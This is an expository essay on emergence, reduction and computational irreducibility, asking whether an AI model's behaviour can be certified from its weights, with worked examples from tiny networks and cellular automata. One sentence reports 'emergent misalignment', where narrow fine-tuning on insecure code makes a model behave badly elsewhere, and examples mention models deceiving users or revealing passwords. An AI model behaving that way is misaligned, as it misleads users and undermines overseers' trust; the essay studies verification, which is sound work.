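# Emergence and the limits of verifying AI behaviour from its components

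## Emergence, reduction and what it means to certify a model from its parts

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties that its parts do not have. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the example of temperature, which is essentially the average kinetic energy of a vast number of particles. A single particle has no temperature. Philosophers and scientists have argued for well over a century about how far knowing the parts of such a system amounts to knowing the whole.

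A trained AI model is a file of numbers and a program for combining them. Its developer can read every number exactly, whereas nobody can measure every part of a brain that way. But the guarantees people want, such as that the model will never deceive a user, are about what all the numbers do together. Whether analysing the parts could ever provide such a guarantee depends partly on what kind of emergence connects them to the model's behaviour.

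### Weights, neurons, layers and tokens

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A common choice is max(0, total), which turns negative totals into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training means running the network on examples and adjusting the weights many times, each time slightly and in whatever direction reduces the error, so no programmer chooses the individual values.

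Language models are large networks that work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Besides neurons, they contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. One forward pass takes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the next pass. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, and each pass takes in the tokens produced before it.

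A component is any part of a model or system that someone separates out for analysis, such as a weight, a neuron, a layer, a software module or a subset of the training data. A whole-model property is a claim about what the complete model does over a stated range of inputs. For example, "This weight is 0.23" describes a component, while "No English prompt makes the model reveal the password in its instructions" is a whole-model property. It cannot be true or false of a single weight.

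A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x + y)
h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2

| x | y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Neither hidden neuron computes this, because h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 comes on only when both are. Still, we can derive the network's complete behaviour in four lines of arithmetic. The derivation needs the wiring as well as the neurons. If the −2 were changed to −1, the same two hidden neurons would give an output of 1 whenever *at least* one input is on.

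### Reduction and the two kinds of emergence

Reduction means fully accounting for a property of a whole by its parts and their arrangement, as the table above does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as combining two ideas in tension, that the whole depends on its parts but is also to some degree autonomous from them.

Accounts of emergence differ on how autonomous an emergent property is from the system's parts. Under weak emergence, the parts fix the property, but one can derive it from them only by working through the system's steps, as a simulation does. Under strong emergence, nobody could deduce the property, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement.

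The distinction is old. In the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill (1843) contrasted mechanics, where the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects, with chemistry, where water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, called a whole emergent if no one could deduce its characteristic behaviour, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its components in isolation or in other combinations. The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the universe from them.

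Whether a property counts as emergent depends on what counts as knowledge of the parts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi observes in his notebook page *Emergent Properties* that sane reductionists have always included interactions among the things they study. If "properties of the parts" excludes interactions, the notion of emergence is trivial, because even pressure and volume would qualify. The notion is substantive only if knowledge of the parts includes the relations between them. By that standard, the two-neuron network is not puzzling. Its behaviour looks emergent only to someone who has seen h1 and h2 but not the third line, which gives the output weights.

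### Three things AI researchers call "emergent"

In machine learning, "emergence" most often refers to abilities that appear as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. One example was arithmetic, where the scores of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rose sharply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights), 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

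Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the ruler was producing the jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly with size. If a five-digit answer scores only when every digit is correct, and the digits are independent, accuracy is about p⁵. As p goes from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%, which on a chart looks like an ability switching on. Count the wrong digits instead, 5(1 − p), and the same three models make 3.5, 2 and 0.5 errors, an even decline. (Digits are not really independent, as the paper concedes; the approximation is only meant to match the shape of the curves.)

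The evidence fitted this account well. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by edit distance, improvement became smooth. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance on plain accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, more than 92% of the abilities annotators had marked as emergent appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit.

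Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this, warning that exact matching could disguise gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the models' loss (a graded measure of how much probability a model gives the right answer) was already improving at sizes where accuracy was still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps where progress could be hidden.

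Later findings fall between the two positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two sets of exam questions improved markedly only once a model's training loss had fallen below a certain point, whether performance was measured by accuracy or by either of two continuous measures. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. They tracked the probability of the correct next token on small tasks such as continuing a repeated string. The probability stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump came at a different time in each run and on average earlier in the larger models, and it never occurred in some of the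 smaller ones.

The leap coincided with a change in the attention heads. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, most of the missing ability appeared. No single head accounted for the improvement. The repetition task required two heads, one that attended to the previous token and another that copied from earlier in the text.

These models are tiny by current standards, and late in training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" means "within 1,000 steps". But probability is a continuous measure, so the mirage argument does not account for a jump in it. The choice of metric seems to explain a large share of the jumps reported in 2022, but not all of them. Forecasting remains hard on either view. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as an unsolved problem.

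Scaling curves show how performance changes across different models, not what can be derived from the parts of one finished model. The two questions are easy to confuse. Schaeffer's paper tested whether performance rises smoothly with size, but he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". A property can appear smoothly as models grow even if no component of any model has it, and the two-neuron network has a property that its neurons lack without any scaling.

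That older sense, in which a whole has behaviour that its parts lack, is the one that matters for certification. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, explicitly separates it from the scaling sense and builds a clear example. The example is a grid of cells, with 18,658 weights in all, in which every cell uses the same rule to update itself from its immediate neighbours. Training scored only one corner of the grid, on whether an arithmetic expression was well formed. The rest of the grid organised itself into a pattern resembling the chart that a standard parsing algorithm would fill in. Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which emergence requires a new and simpler description of the system that still predicts what it does, but does not have to be abrupt.

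"Emergent misalignment" is the name of an experimental finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Calling this "emergent" implies nothing about whether anyone could have derived the result from the weights.

### Testing, explaining and certifying

Three activities that all pass for "checking a model" give different kinds of assurance.

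Testing runs the model on some inputs and checks the outputs. It is the only one of the three that scales easily, but it can miss failures on inputs nobody tried. After training on expressions of at most 12 symbols, Wei's grid classified expressions of 1,000 symbols with 100% accuracy. The well-formed expressions in that test were all flat, without deep nesting. On purely nested expressions two or more levels deep, the same model failed from the start. Wei found this failure by looking for it; the model would have scored perfectly on a test suite of only flat expressions, however large.

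Explaining a behaviour means describing how the components produce it. In the two-neuron network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 cancels the count when it reaches two. This explanation is correct for the four inputs in the table. But when x and y are both 0.5, the output is 1, the same as if one input were on and the other off. Anyone who took the explanation as a description of the network in general would be wrong about most of the inputs the network can accept.

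To certify a model is to establish that it meets a specification for *every* input in a stated range. A specification is a statement of the required behaviour that is precise enough to check by proof or test. One example is "whenever x and y both lie between 0 and 1, so does the output". Let s = x + y, so that s lies between 0 and 2. If s is at most 1, h2 is zero and the output is s. If s is more than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. The output lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, so these two cases prove the specification for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. The proof does not cover inputs outside the range, and the guarantee fails for some of them. For example, the output is −1 at x = 3, y = 0.

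Certifying a model does not require understanding it. If the stated range is just the four rows of the table, running all four certifies the behaviour, even if no one knows what h2 is for. Running every input is impractical for language models, even with short prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, so a certificate for all of them has to come from an argument about the model's structure.

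### From readable weights to certified behaviour

People who hope to certify a model from its parts reason that the weights fix the model's behaviour and anyone who has the file can read the weights, so someone who has the file can certify the behaviour from them.

The opening claim is slightly incomplete. Weights determine behaviour only together with the program that runs them, the input, and the random choices made in picking tokens. If the model can browse the web or run code, its later inputs also depend on the results. A certificate can account for these dependencies by carefully stating the conditions it covers. The reading claim is true, but the conclusion does not follow from these claims.

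Broad identified one of the hidden premises in the inference from parts to whole. He argued that predicting a whole requires knowing both how the parts behave separately and the law by which their behaviours combine, and that neither follows from the other. For example, someone who measures the flow from each of two taps on its own cannot be sure what both will deliver together, because they may share a pipe. People who think they have predicted a whole from its parts alone are relying on a law of combination so familiar that they no longer notice it.

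A neural network is an easy case in one respect, because its program contains the full law of combination for weights and neurons. It resembles Broad's clock, whose behaviour someone who had never seen a clock could work out from its construction and the general rules of mechanics. But most people who analyse networks look for larger components with a recognisable function, which they usually identify by observing the component on a sample of inputs. As with the taps, a component may behave differently when other parts of the network are active in a combination the sample did not include.

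The inference also assumes that the property to be verified has been specified precisely. Computing with the weights gives numbers, in this case token probabilities. "The output lies between 0 and 1" is already a statement about numbers, but "the model never deceives a user" also depends on facts outside the model, such as what is true and what the user believes. Someone has to write a precise statement that captures enough of what people mean by deception, and they can't get it from reading the weights.

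Even when a consequence follows from known facts, people may be unable to derive it. Anderson pointed out that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it. The two-neuron proof was easy because the output depends only on x + y and changes form at only one point that matters. A trained model with billions of weights may have comparable shortcuts for some properties and none for others, and we can know all the weights without knowing which properties have shortcuts.

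## Strong emergence and whether a computer program can have it

A model whose behaviour follows from its weights may still be hard to certify, because nobody has found a practical way to derive that behaviour. Strong emergence would be a worse problem, since the behaviour would not follow from the weights and no amount of computing could derive it from them. Philosophers developed the idea for chemistry, living things and minds, so whether a program could have it depends on exactly what they claimed.

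### What the doctrine claims

Broad took silver chloride as an example. He accepted that silver and chlorine completely determine its properties, since the two elements combined in the right way always give a substance with those properties. But as far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could learn the properties only by studying silver chloride itself, even with complete knowledge of silver, chlorine and their other compounds. Broad called a law that connects parts to a whole in this way "trans-ordinal", because it links one level of organisation to the next and cannot be deduced from laws found at lower levels.

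To rule out difficulty as the reason a property can't be deduced, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who can see the structure of atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce how ammonia forms and that it dissolves in water, but if chemistry is emergent, it has to observe samples to learn these things. Either way, Broad thought, the archangel could predict the changes ammonia causes in the nose and nerves, but not that a smell would come with them or what ammonia would smell like.

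McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, read Broad and his predecessors as claiming that some structures of particles give the whole fundamental causal powers of its own. These powers would be "configurational forces", which act only when matter is arranged in certain ways and add to the ordinary forces of physics. McLaughlin found no philosophical mistake in this view, but he thought it was false and that it lost its following because quantum mechanics arrived just after Broad's book. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history and attribute more of the decline to philosophical criticism.

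The usual modern definition of strong emergence comes from David Chalmers. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers 2002) defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent relative to a chosen lower level if it arises from that level but facts about it could not be deduced, even in principle, from the facts at that level. His better-known paper, *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), uses almost the same words. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the system. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what seeing red is like, and that it seems coherent to imagine a physically identical world in which nobody is conscious. Physicalists, who hold that the physical facts settle all the others, reject this conclusion. Chalmers largely agrees with them about chemistry, biology and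 economics, because he thinks a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the rest.

Chalmers also separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. The feeling of pain would be an emergent quality. Behaviour would be emergent if the parts themselves, when arranged in a certain way, did something that the lower-level laws do not predict. A system could have either without the other.

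### Kim's argument against downward causation

Emergent behaviour requires downward causation, in which a property of the whole changes what the parts do. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, argues that emergentists need downward causation but cannot have it.

Suppose a pain makes someone anxious, and both feelings are emergent, each arising from a brain state. Call the state under the pain P and the state under the anxiety A. Once A is present, so is the anxiety, whatever happened earlier, so the pain can have caused the anxiety only by causing A. But P was enough to guarantee the pain, and the pain was enough to bring about A, so P was enough to bring about A and the pain contributes nothing further. The pain arises from P but is not caused by it in the ordinary sense, so it can't be a middle link in a causal chain from P to A. An emergentist could insist that P and the pain each cause A independently,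 like two stones hitting a target at the same moment, but that coincidence would have to recur every time a feeling had an effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the argument into five premises, and most positions in the debate amount to rejecting one of them.

| Premise | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
| An emergent feature needs a base, and the base guarantees it | Substance dualists and some strong emergentists |
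| Emergent features are real | Eliminativists |
| Emergent features have effects | Epiphenomenalists, who think consciousness is real but does nothing |
| Emergent features are distinct from their bases | Reductionists, including Kim for most properties |
| Every physical effect has a purely physical cause | Most strong emergentists |

Weak emergentists keep all five and argue that a whole and its parts do not compete as causes.

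Defenders of strong emergence usually reply that physics has gaps. In *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), Jessica Wilson requires a strongly emergent feature to have at least one power that its base lacks. If pain has such a power, P alone was not enough for A, and Kim's argument fails. Wilson has also pointed out that physicists have added fundamental interactions before, such as the weak nuclear force, when the known ones could not explain their observations.

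Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong have a different account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They hold that particles have dispositions that lie dormant until the particles enter the right structure, and then jointly cause the emergent feature. Critics object that the particles had this power all along, so nothing new has emerged. The dispute hardly matters for predicting the whole, because an observer who had seen the particles only in simpler arrangements would have had no sign that the feature would appear.

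These replies seem to show that strong emergence is coherent, but they turn it into the empirical claim that, somewhere, parts inside a whole behave differently than the laws found elsewhere predict. McLaughlin concluded in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for this.

### Why a network's outputs are deducible

A program already contains the laws that govern its parts. The lower level consists of the weights, the program, the input and the random seed, which is the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. The same seed always gives the same sequence of choices.

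Each forward pass is a finite list of arithmetic operations. Anyone who has these four things can work through the list, pass after pass, and get the same tokens as the software. This calculation is a deduction of the output, so by Chalmers's definition no fact about which tokens the model produces can be strongly emergent with respect to that level. Chalmers drew the same conclusion about neural networks in a 1990 note, where he listed them among systems whose emergent properties are deducible, "perhaps with great difficulty".

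Broad's criterion leads to the same conclusion. He allowed the archangel to know how components behave in other, simpler wholes. A chip multiplies two numbers the same way whether it is running a spreadsheet or a language model, so an archangel who had only seen it run spreadsheets could work out how it would behave when running the model.

Under Kim's test, a property is reducible if we can define it by its causes and effects and then find the lower-level state that has those causes and effects. Kim doubted that anyone could define the feeling of pain this way. But "reveals the password when a user asks for it" is already a statement about inputs and outputs, as are most of the whole-model properties that people want to certify.

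One apparent counterexample is that the same model, given the same prompt and seed, sometimes produces different replies. A common cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. Graphics chips split long sums among many threads and may combine the pieces in whatever order they finish. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and every later pass then starts from different text.

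In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) gives this variation as one source of unpredictability in language models. It doesn't make the output less deducible, because the order of the additions is itself a low-level fact, and the calculation has one answer once the order is included. But a certificate must either fix the order or hold for every order the hardware might use. Havlík also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a trained network as much as replacing all its starting weights. This sensitivity in training doesn't make the finished model's output less deducible either, because the final weights are in the file.

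The deduction assumes that the chip does what the program specifies. If silicon had a dormant disposition of O'Connor and Wong's kind, which became active only when a chip ran a large language model, the physical machine could depart from the calculation. But the chip would then be making arithmetic errors, which engineers could catch by repeating the same sums on another machine or inside another program. Certificates for software already assume that the hardware works, and this would be one more way for that assumption to fail.

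### Papers that find strong emergence in computers

Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, argues that the properties of semiconductors are strongly emergent and that digital computers show downward causation. He accepts Chalmers's definition but applies it through a test that is easier to meet, counting a phenomenon as strongly emergent if physicists can derive it only by using concepts they learned from the higher level. He quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett, who said that nobody had come close to deriving Ohm's law from microscopic principles without assumptions they would hardly have thought of unless they already knew the answer.

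This is a serious point about how physicists find derivations, but needing a hint to find one does not show that none exists. Ellis answers that the lower level does not by itself imply the higher-level concepts, so something has to come in from above. This does happen in certification, where a person writes the specification and no weight contains the concept of a password. But as Kim points out, a definition is not an extra premise in a proof. Once someone has defined "reveals the password" as producing a certain string, arithmetic determines whether the model does so on a given input.

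Even if Ellis is right about semiconductors, the emergence he describes is between electrons and the materials in a chip. Someone certifying a model starts several levels higher, with the weights and the program.

His downward causation works through electrical potentials that vary over time. Roughly, as a program runs, the voltages in the chip change, which changes the forces on its electrons. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) distinguishes two ways a whole might affect its parts. He found it hard to make sense of a whole altering its parts at the very moment when those parts make it what it is, which looks circular. But a whole often affects its parts a little later, as when Kim walks to the kitchen and his limbs end up there. A running program does the same, since it is a pattern of voltages that affects later voltages. Kim suggests that such cases may involve one causal process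 that we can describe at two levels. "The program switched the transistor off" is then a good explanation, but it does not mean that the chip produces any output that the arithmetic would not have given.

*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) argues that an actual program, Conway's Game of Life, shows strong emergence. The game is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Schmickl ran the game 3,030 times, for 5,000 steps each, on a grid of 201 by 201 cells. The great majority of runs drifted towards about 2.9% of cells alive, whether the random starting pattern had 7% alive or 70%. Models that he built from the rules alone, without simulating the game, failed to predict this figure, and he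 concluded that it should count as strongly emergent.

Yet each of those 3,030 runs used only the rules and a starting grid, so each was a deduction of the final density from the lower level. Schmickl showed that some natural shortcuts fail, which is evidence of weak emergence. He disagrees with Chalmers partly over the burden of proof. He would presume that a property is strongly emergent until someone finds a model that explains it from the lower level. Under that rule, any fact about a program that people could find only by running it would count as strongly emergent until someone thought of a better method.

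Havlík argues for emergence in language models. He describes emergent phenomena as forming "a new order of existence" with its own laws, which is very close to Broad's view. His evidence is that networks are nonlinear and highly sensitive, and that it is practically impossible to predict from the neurons when an ability will appear. But he also grants that a trained network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic. Together, these points support weak emergence but give no reason to think that a language model follows any law beyond those in its program.

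### If a machine were conscious

Chalmers considers consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence. If he is right, and some AI model is conscious, its weights would leave out what it is like to be that model. Whether they would also leave out something about its behaviour depends on whether its consciousness affects what it does.

If consciousness is an emergent quality without emergent behaviour, as epiphenomenalists think, the model produces exactly the tokens that the arithmetic gives. A certificate that it never reveals a password would be as sound as one for an unconscious model. If the model output "I am in pain", the calculation would fully explain the sentence, whether or not there was any pain. But nobody could certify a specification about experience, such as "the model never suffers", from the weights without a further law connecting computation to feeling.

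Consciousness could affect a certificate about a model's behaviour only by changing the model's outputs, and with a fixed random seed it could do that only by causing the chip to make arithmetic errors. Chalmers thinks the most likely place for downward causation is quantum measurement, in which consciousness plays a part on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. If a model drew its random choices from a quantum device instead of a seed, a conscious model might conceivably bias the draws without causing any arithmetic errors. This would undermine a certificate that only guaranteed a low probability of failure, because that guarantee depends on the draws being fair, but it wouldn't affect a certificate that held for every possible draw. There is no evidence that this happens.

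### What depends on its absence

If language models were like Broad's silver chloride, developers could learn what a complete model does only by observing it. Any regularities they found would extend to further cases only by induction, and each newly trained model might have to be observed afresh. Testing would still catch some failures, but a proof of the model's behaviour from its weights alone would not work, because it would need a premise that the weights don't contain.

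A model's outputs follow from its program, so the output for each input can be deduced, and running the model performs that deduction. Broad could call the mathematical difficulty a "trivial" qualification because he asked only whether a deduction exists. But certifying a model requires someone who can complete the deduction for every input in the stated range.

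## Weak emergence: behaviour that must be computed step by step

Even when a system's behaviour follows from its parts, the only way to derive it may be to work through the system's steps one by one. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines a state of a whole system as weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, "but only by simulation". Simulating means applying the rules to every part to get the system's next state, then repeating this for as long as necessary. The formula for a falling stone, by contrast, is a shortcut that gives the stone's position after ten seconds without anyone working out where it was after nine.

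### Bedau's definition in the Game of Life

Bedau's main illustration is Conway's Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells that Schmickl ran 3,030 times. We can predict some patterns without simulating them. In a two-by-two block of live cells, each cell has three live neighbours and survives. No dead cell beside the block has more than two live neighbours, so none becomes live and the block never changes. A row of three live cells, called a blinker, flips between horizontal and vertical forever. A glider is a five-cell pattern that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, and a glider gun is a larger pattern that sends out new gliders indefinitely.

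Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly, leaving debris and sending out gliders. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. Apart from the escaping gliders, it settles after 1,103 steps into unchanging patterns and blinkers that fit in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Even Bedau's standard example needs a small proof as well as a simulation. Simulating 1,103 steps does not show what happens at step one million, so the answer also depends on a short argument that blocks and blinkers repeat for ever if nothing touches them, and that the departing gliders never touch anything.

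For contrast, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2003) describes a game called Spreading Life, in which a dead cell with a live neighbour comes alive and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square with (2t + 1)² live cells after t steps. The population at step one million is not weakly emergent, because we can find it with one multiplication instead of simulating every earlier step.

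Bedau later restated the idea in terms of explanation. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), he calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if its explanation from the parts is incompressible, meaning that no shorter explanation will do. Explaining the property requires following the local interactions one after another, which he calls "crawling the causal web".

An obvious objection is that this measures people's ignorance. Nobody has found a shortcut for the R pentomino, but a better mathematician might. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that Jessica Wilson has objected along these lines that weak emergence is only a fact about what people can know. Bedau replies that his definition depends on which derivations exist, not which ones people have discovered. If a new Newton found a shortcut, that would change only which properties we *think* are weakly emergent. A calculator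 many orders of magnitude faster than any human would still have to go through the steps. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, also argues that incompressibility is objective because it does not depend on our cognitive abilities.

This reply defends the definition, but not the claim that any particular property meets it. Bedau says only that there is no other way "as far as anyone knows", and nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Also, someone who has already run the R pentomino can record the answer in a table and look it up in one step. The absence of a shortcut is therefore meaningful only for a method that must handle many starting patterns or arbitrarily late times. Bedau accepts that there is no sharp line, since properties are derivable without simulation to varying degrees.

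### What is proved about computational irreducibility

Bedau equates weak emergence with computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if no method predicts it substantially faster than running it. Finding its state after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing an equally long calculation.

Wolfram studied automata simpler than Life. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible combinations of three cell values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules produce patterns that soon settle down or repeat. Others produce patterns that look random, or structures that move and interact in complicated ways. Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments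 that most rules of these last two kinds are irreducible.

Mathematicians have proved a narrower result about Life and the elementary automaton Rule 110. Both are universal, which means that with a suitable starting pattern they can carry out any computation a computer can. In Life, streams of gliders act as signals, and arrangements of glider guns and other patterns act as logic gates. Someone could therefore build a starting pattern that settles down only if a chosen program eventually stops. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever stops (the undecidability of the halting problem), so no algorithm can determine for every Life pattern whether it ever settles.

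This result only rules out a single method that works for every pattern. Some patterns, such as the block, are still easy to predict. The result also applies only when the number of steps has no limit, since anyone can find out whether a pattern settles within 10,000 steps by running it. It doesn't show that predicting step 10,000 takes about 10,000 steps of work. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call Wolfram's definition of irreducibility somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines. For lack of a better choice, they treat irreducibility and undecidability as the same thing.

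In Rule 110, many blocks of cells can't occur after the first steps, so a program that updates 21 cells at a time can then discard about 97% of its table of rules. This reduces the work by a constant factor but does not make Rule 110 decidable.

### Proving something about every run

Even if nobody can predict a single run of a system without computing each step, it may be possible to prove a fact about all its runs. Such proofs usually use an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step, so they do not have to trace the steps one by one.

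The Game of Life illustrates this because a change can spread by at most one cell per step, including diagonally. If two grids start out identical except for one cell, then after t steps they can differ only at cells within t moves of that cell, counting a diagonal move as one.

The proof uses only the rule for a single step. At the start, the statement is true because the grids differ at only one cell. Suppose it is true after t steps, and consider any cell more than t + 1 moves away. That cell and its eight neighbours are all more than t moves away, so they have the same values in both grids, and the rule gives the cell the same next value in both. The statement is therefore true after t + 1 steps and, by induction, after any number of steps.

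No influence in Life can travel faster than one cell per step, which Bedau calls the speed of light. So nothing that starts 2,000 cells from the R pentomino can alter its first 1,103 steps. The proof of this speed limit covers every starting grid, including those that act as computers and whose long-run behaviour no general method can determine.

A regularity found by running a system is weaker evidence. Bedau describes a variant called 3-3 Life, in which a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. He says that every starting pattern quickly collapses into a few unchanging patterns and blinkers. He calls this a law but says people learn it by observation, so they could have missed a rare exception. He also ran one random grid in ordinary Life, and it settled down after many hundreds of steps. Someone who had tested only grids like that one might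 wrongly conclude that no Life pattern grows for ever, when in fact a glider gun does.

However, an invariant proves only what follows from it. For example, we can't work out from the speed limit alone whether the R pentomino stops growing. Rice's theorem also limits which questions about programs any general method can answer.

### Simpler descriptions of complicated rules

Another way to avoid tracing every step is coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some distinctions. Temperature, for example, is a coarse-graining of the motion of particles. Rizi points out that a simpler description can still give good predictions without most of the detail, which is why engineers can build bridges without studying quantum field theory.

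Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse-grainings of all 256 elementary automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a summary that turned each block into one coarse cell. They then looked for a rule for the coarse cells such that, for every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising gave exactly the same result as summarising first and running the coarse rule for one step.

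Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, shows how this can work. Its complete table is short:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with a single cell, which was 1 only if all three were 1. These new cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step.

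We can check this from the table. Two adjacent cells both become 1 only if the four cells that determine them were 1111 or 1001. The next cell can't also become 1 after 1001, because its combination would start with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 gives a 1. So three 1s in a row can come only from five in a row, five only from seven, and so on. Stretches of three or more 1s shrink by one cell at each end per step, and new ones never form. A row that starts without three 1s together will never have them, however random it looks.

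Changing one of the discarded details can alter Rule 146's fine-grained pattern over an unlimited distance and time, but the coarse pattern stays the same.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including some in each of Wolfram's classes. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the equivalents made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Rule 154 belongs to one of Wolfram's simple classes, so apparent complexity is not a reliable guide to which rules can be coarse-grained. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they failed on these 16 only because they lacked computing power.

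Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells, whereas the earlier systematic search had stopped at four. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 exceptions. It is still unknown whether those rules have any.

An irreducible rule can have a predictable coarse-graining, because the coarse-graining may discard the part that is hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld construct an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The whole system is irreducible because the letters can carry out any computation, but someone who needs to predict only the digits can ignore the letters.

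Israeli and Goldenfeld's example for Rule 110 alone is much less impressive, and they admit that it is trivial. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. If the summary marks each block of five cells as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every coarse cell is 0 from the first coarse step onwards. Although few people would find this useful, it is still a guarantee about every run of a universal system.

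Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, has a more useful coarse-graining. Each 1 is a car, each 0 is an empty space, and a car moves right if the space ahead is empty. Summarising each pair of cells as empty, half full or full gives a three-state rule that tracks the traffic jams.

The system's rules determine which summaries work, and people can choose among those. Developers who want to predict an AI model's behaviour in terms of "honest" and "dishonest" can't assume that a self-contained rule exists at that level.

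### When a high-level description predicts itself

*Software in the natural world* (2024), by Rosas and colleagues, proposes a general test for whether a high-level description is self-contained in the way software is. A programmer can usually predict what a program will do next without knowing the voltages in the chip.

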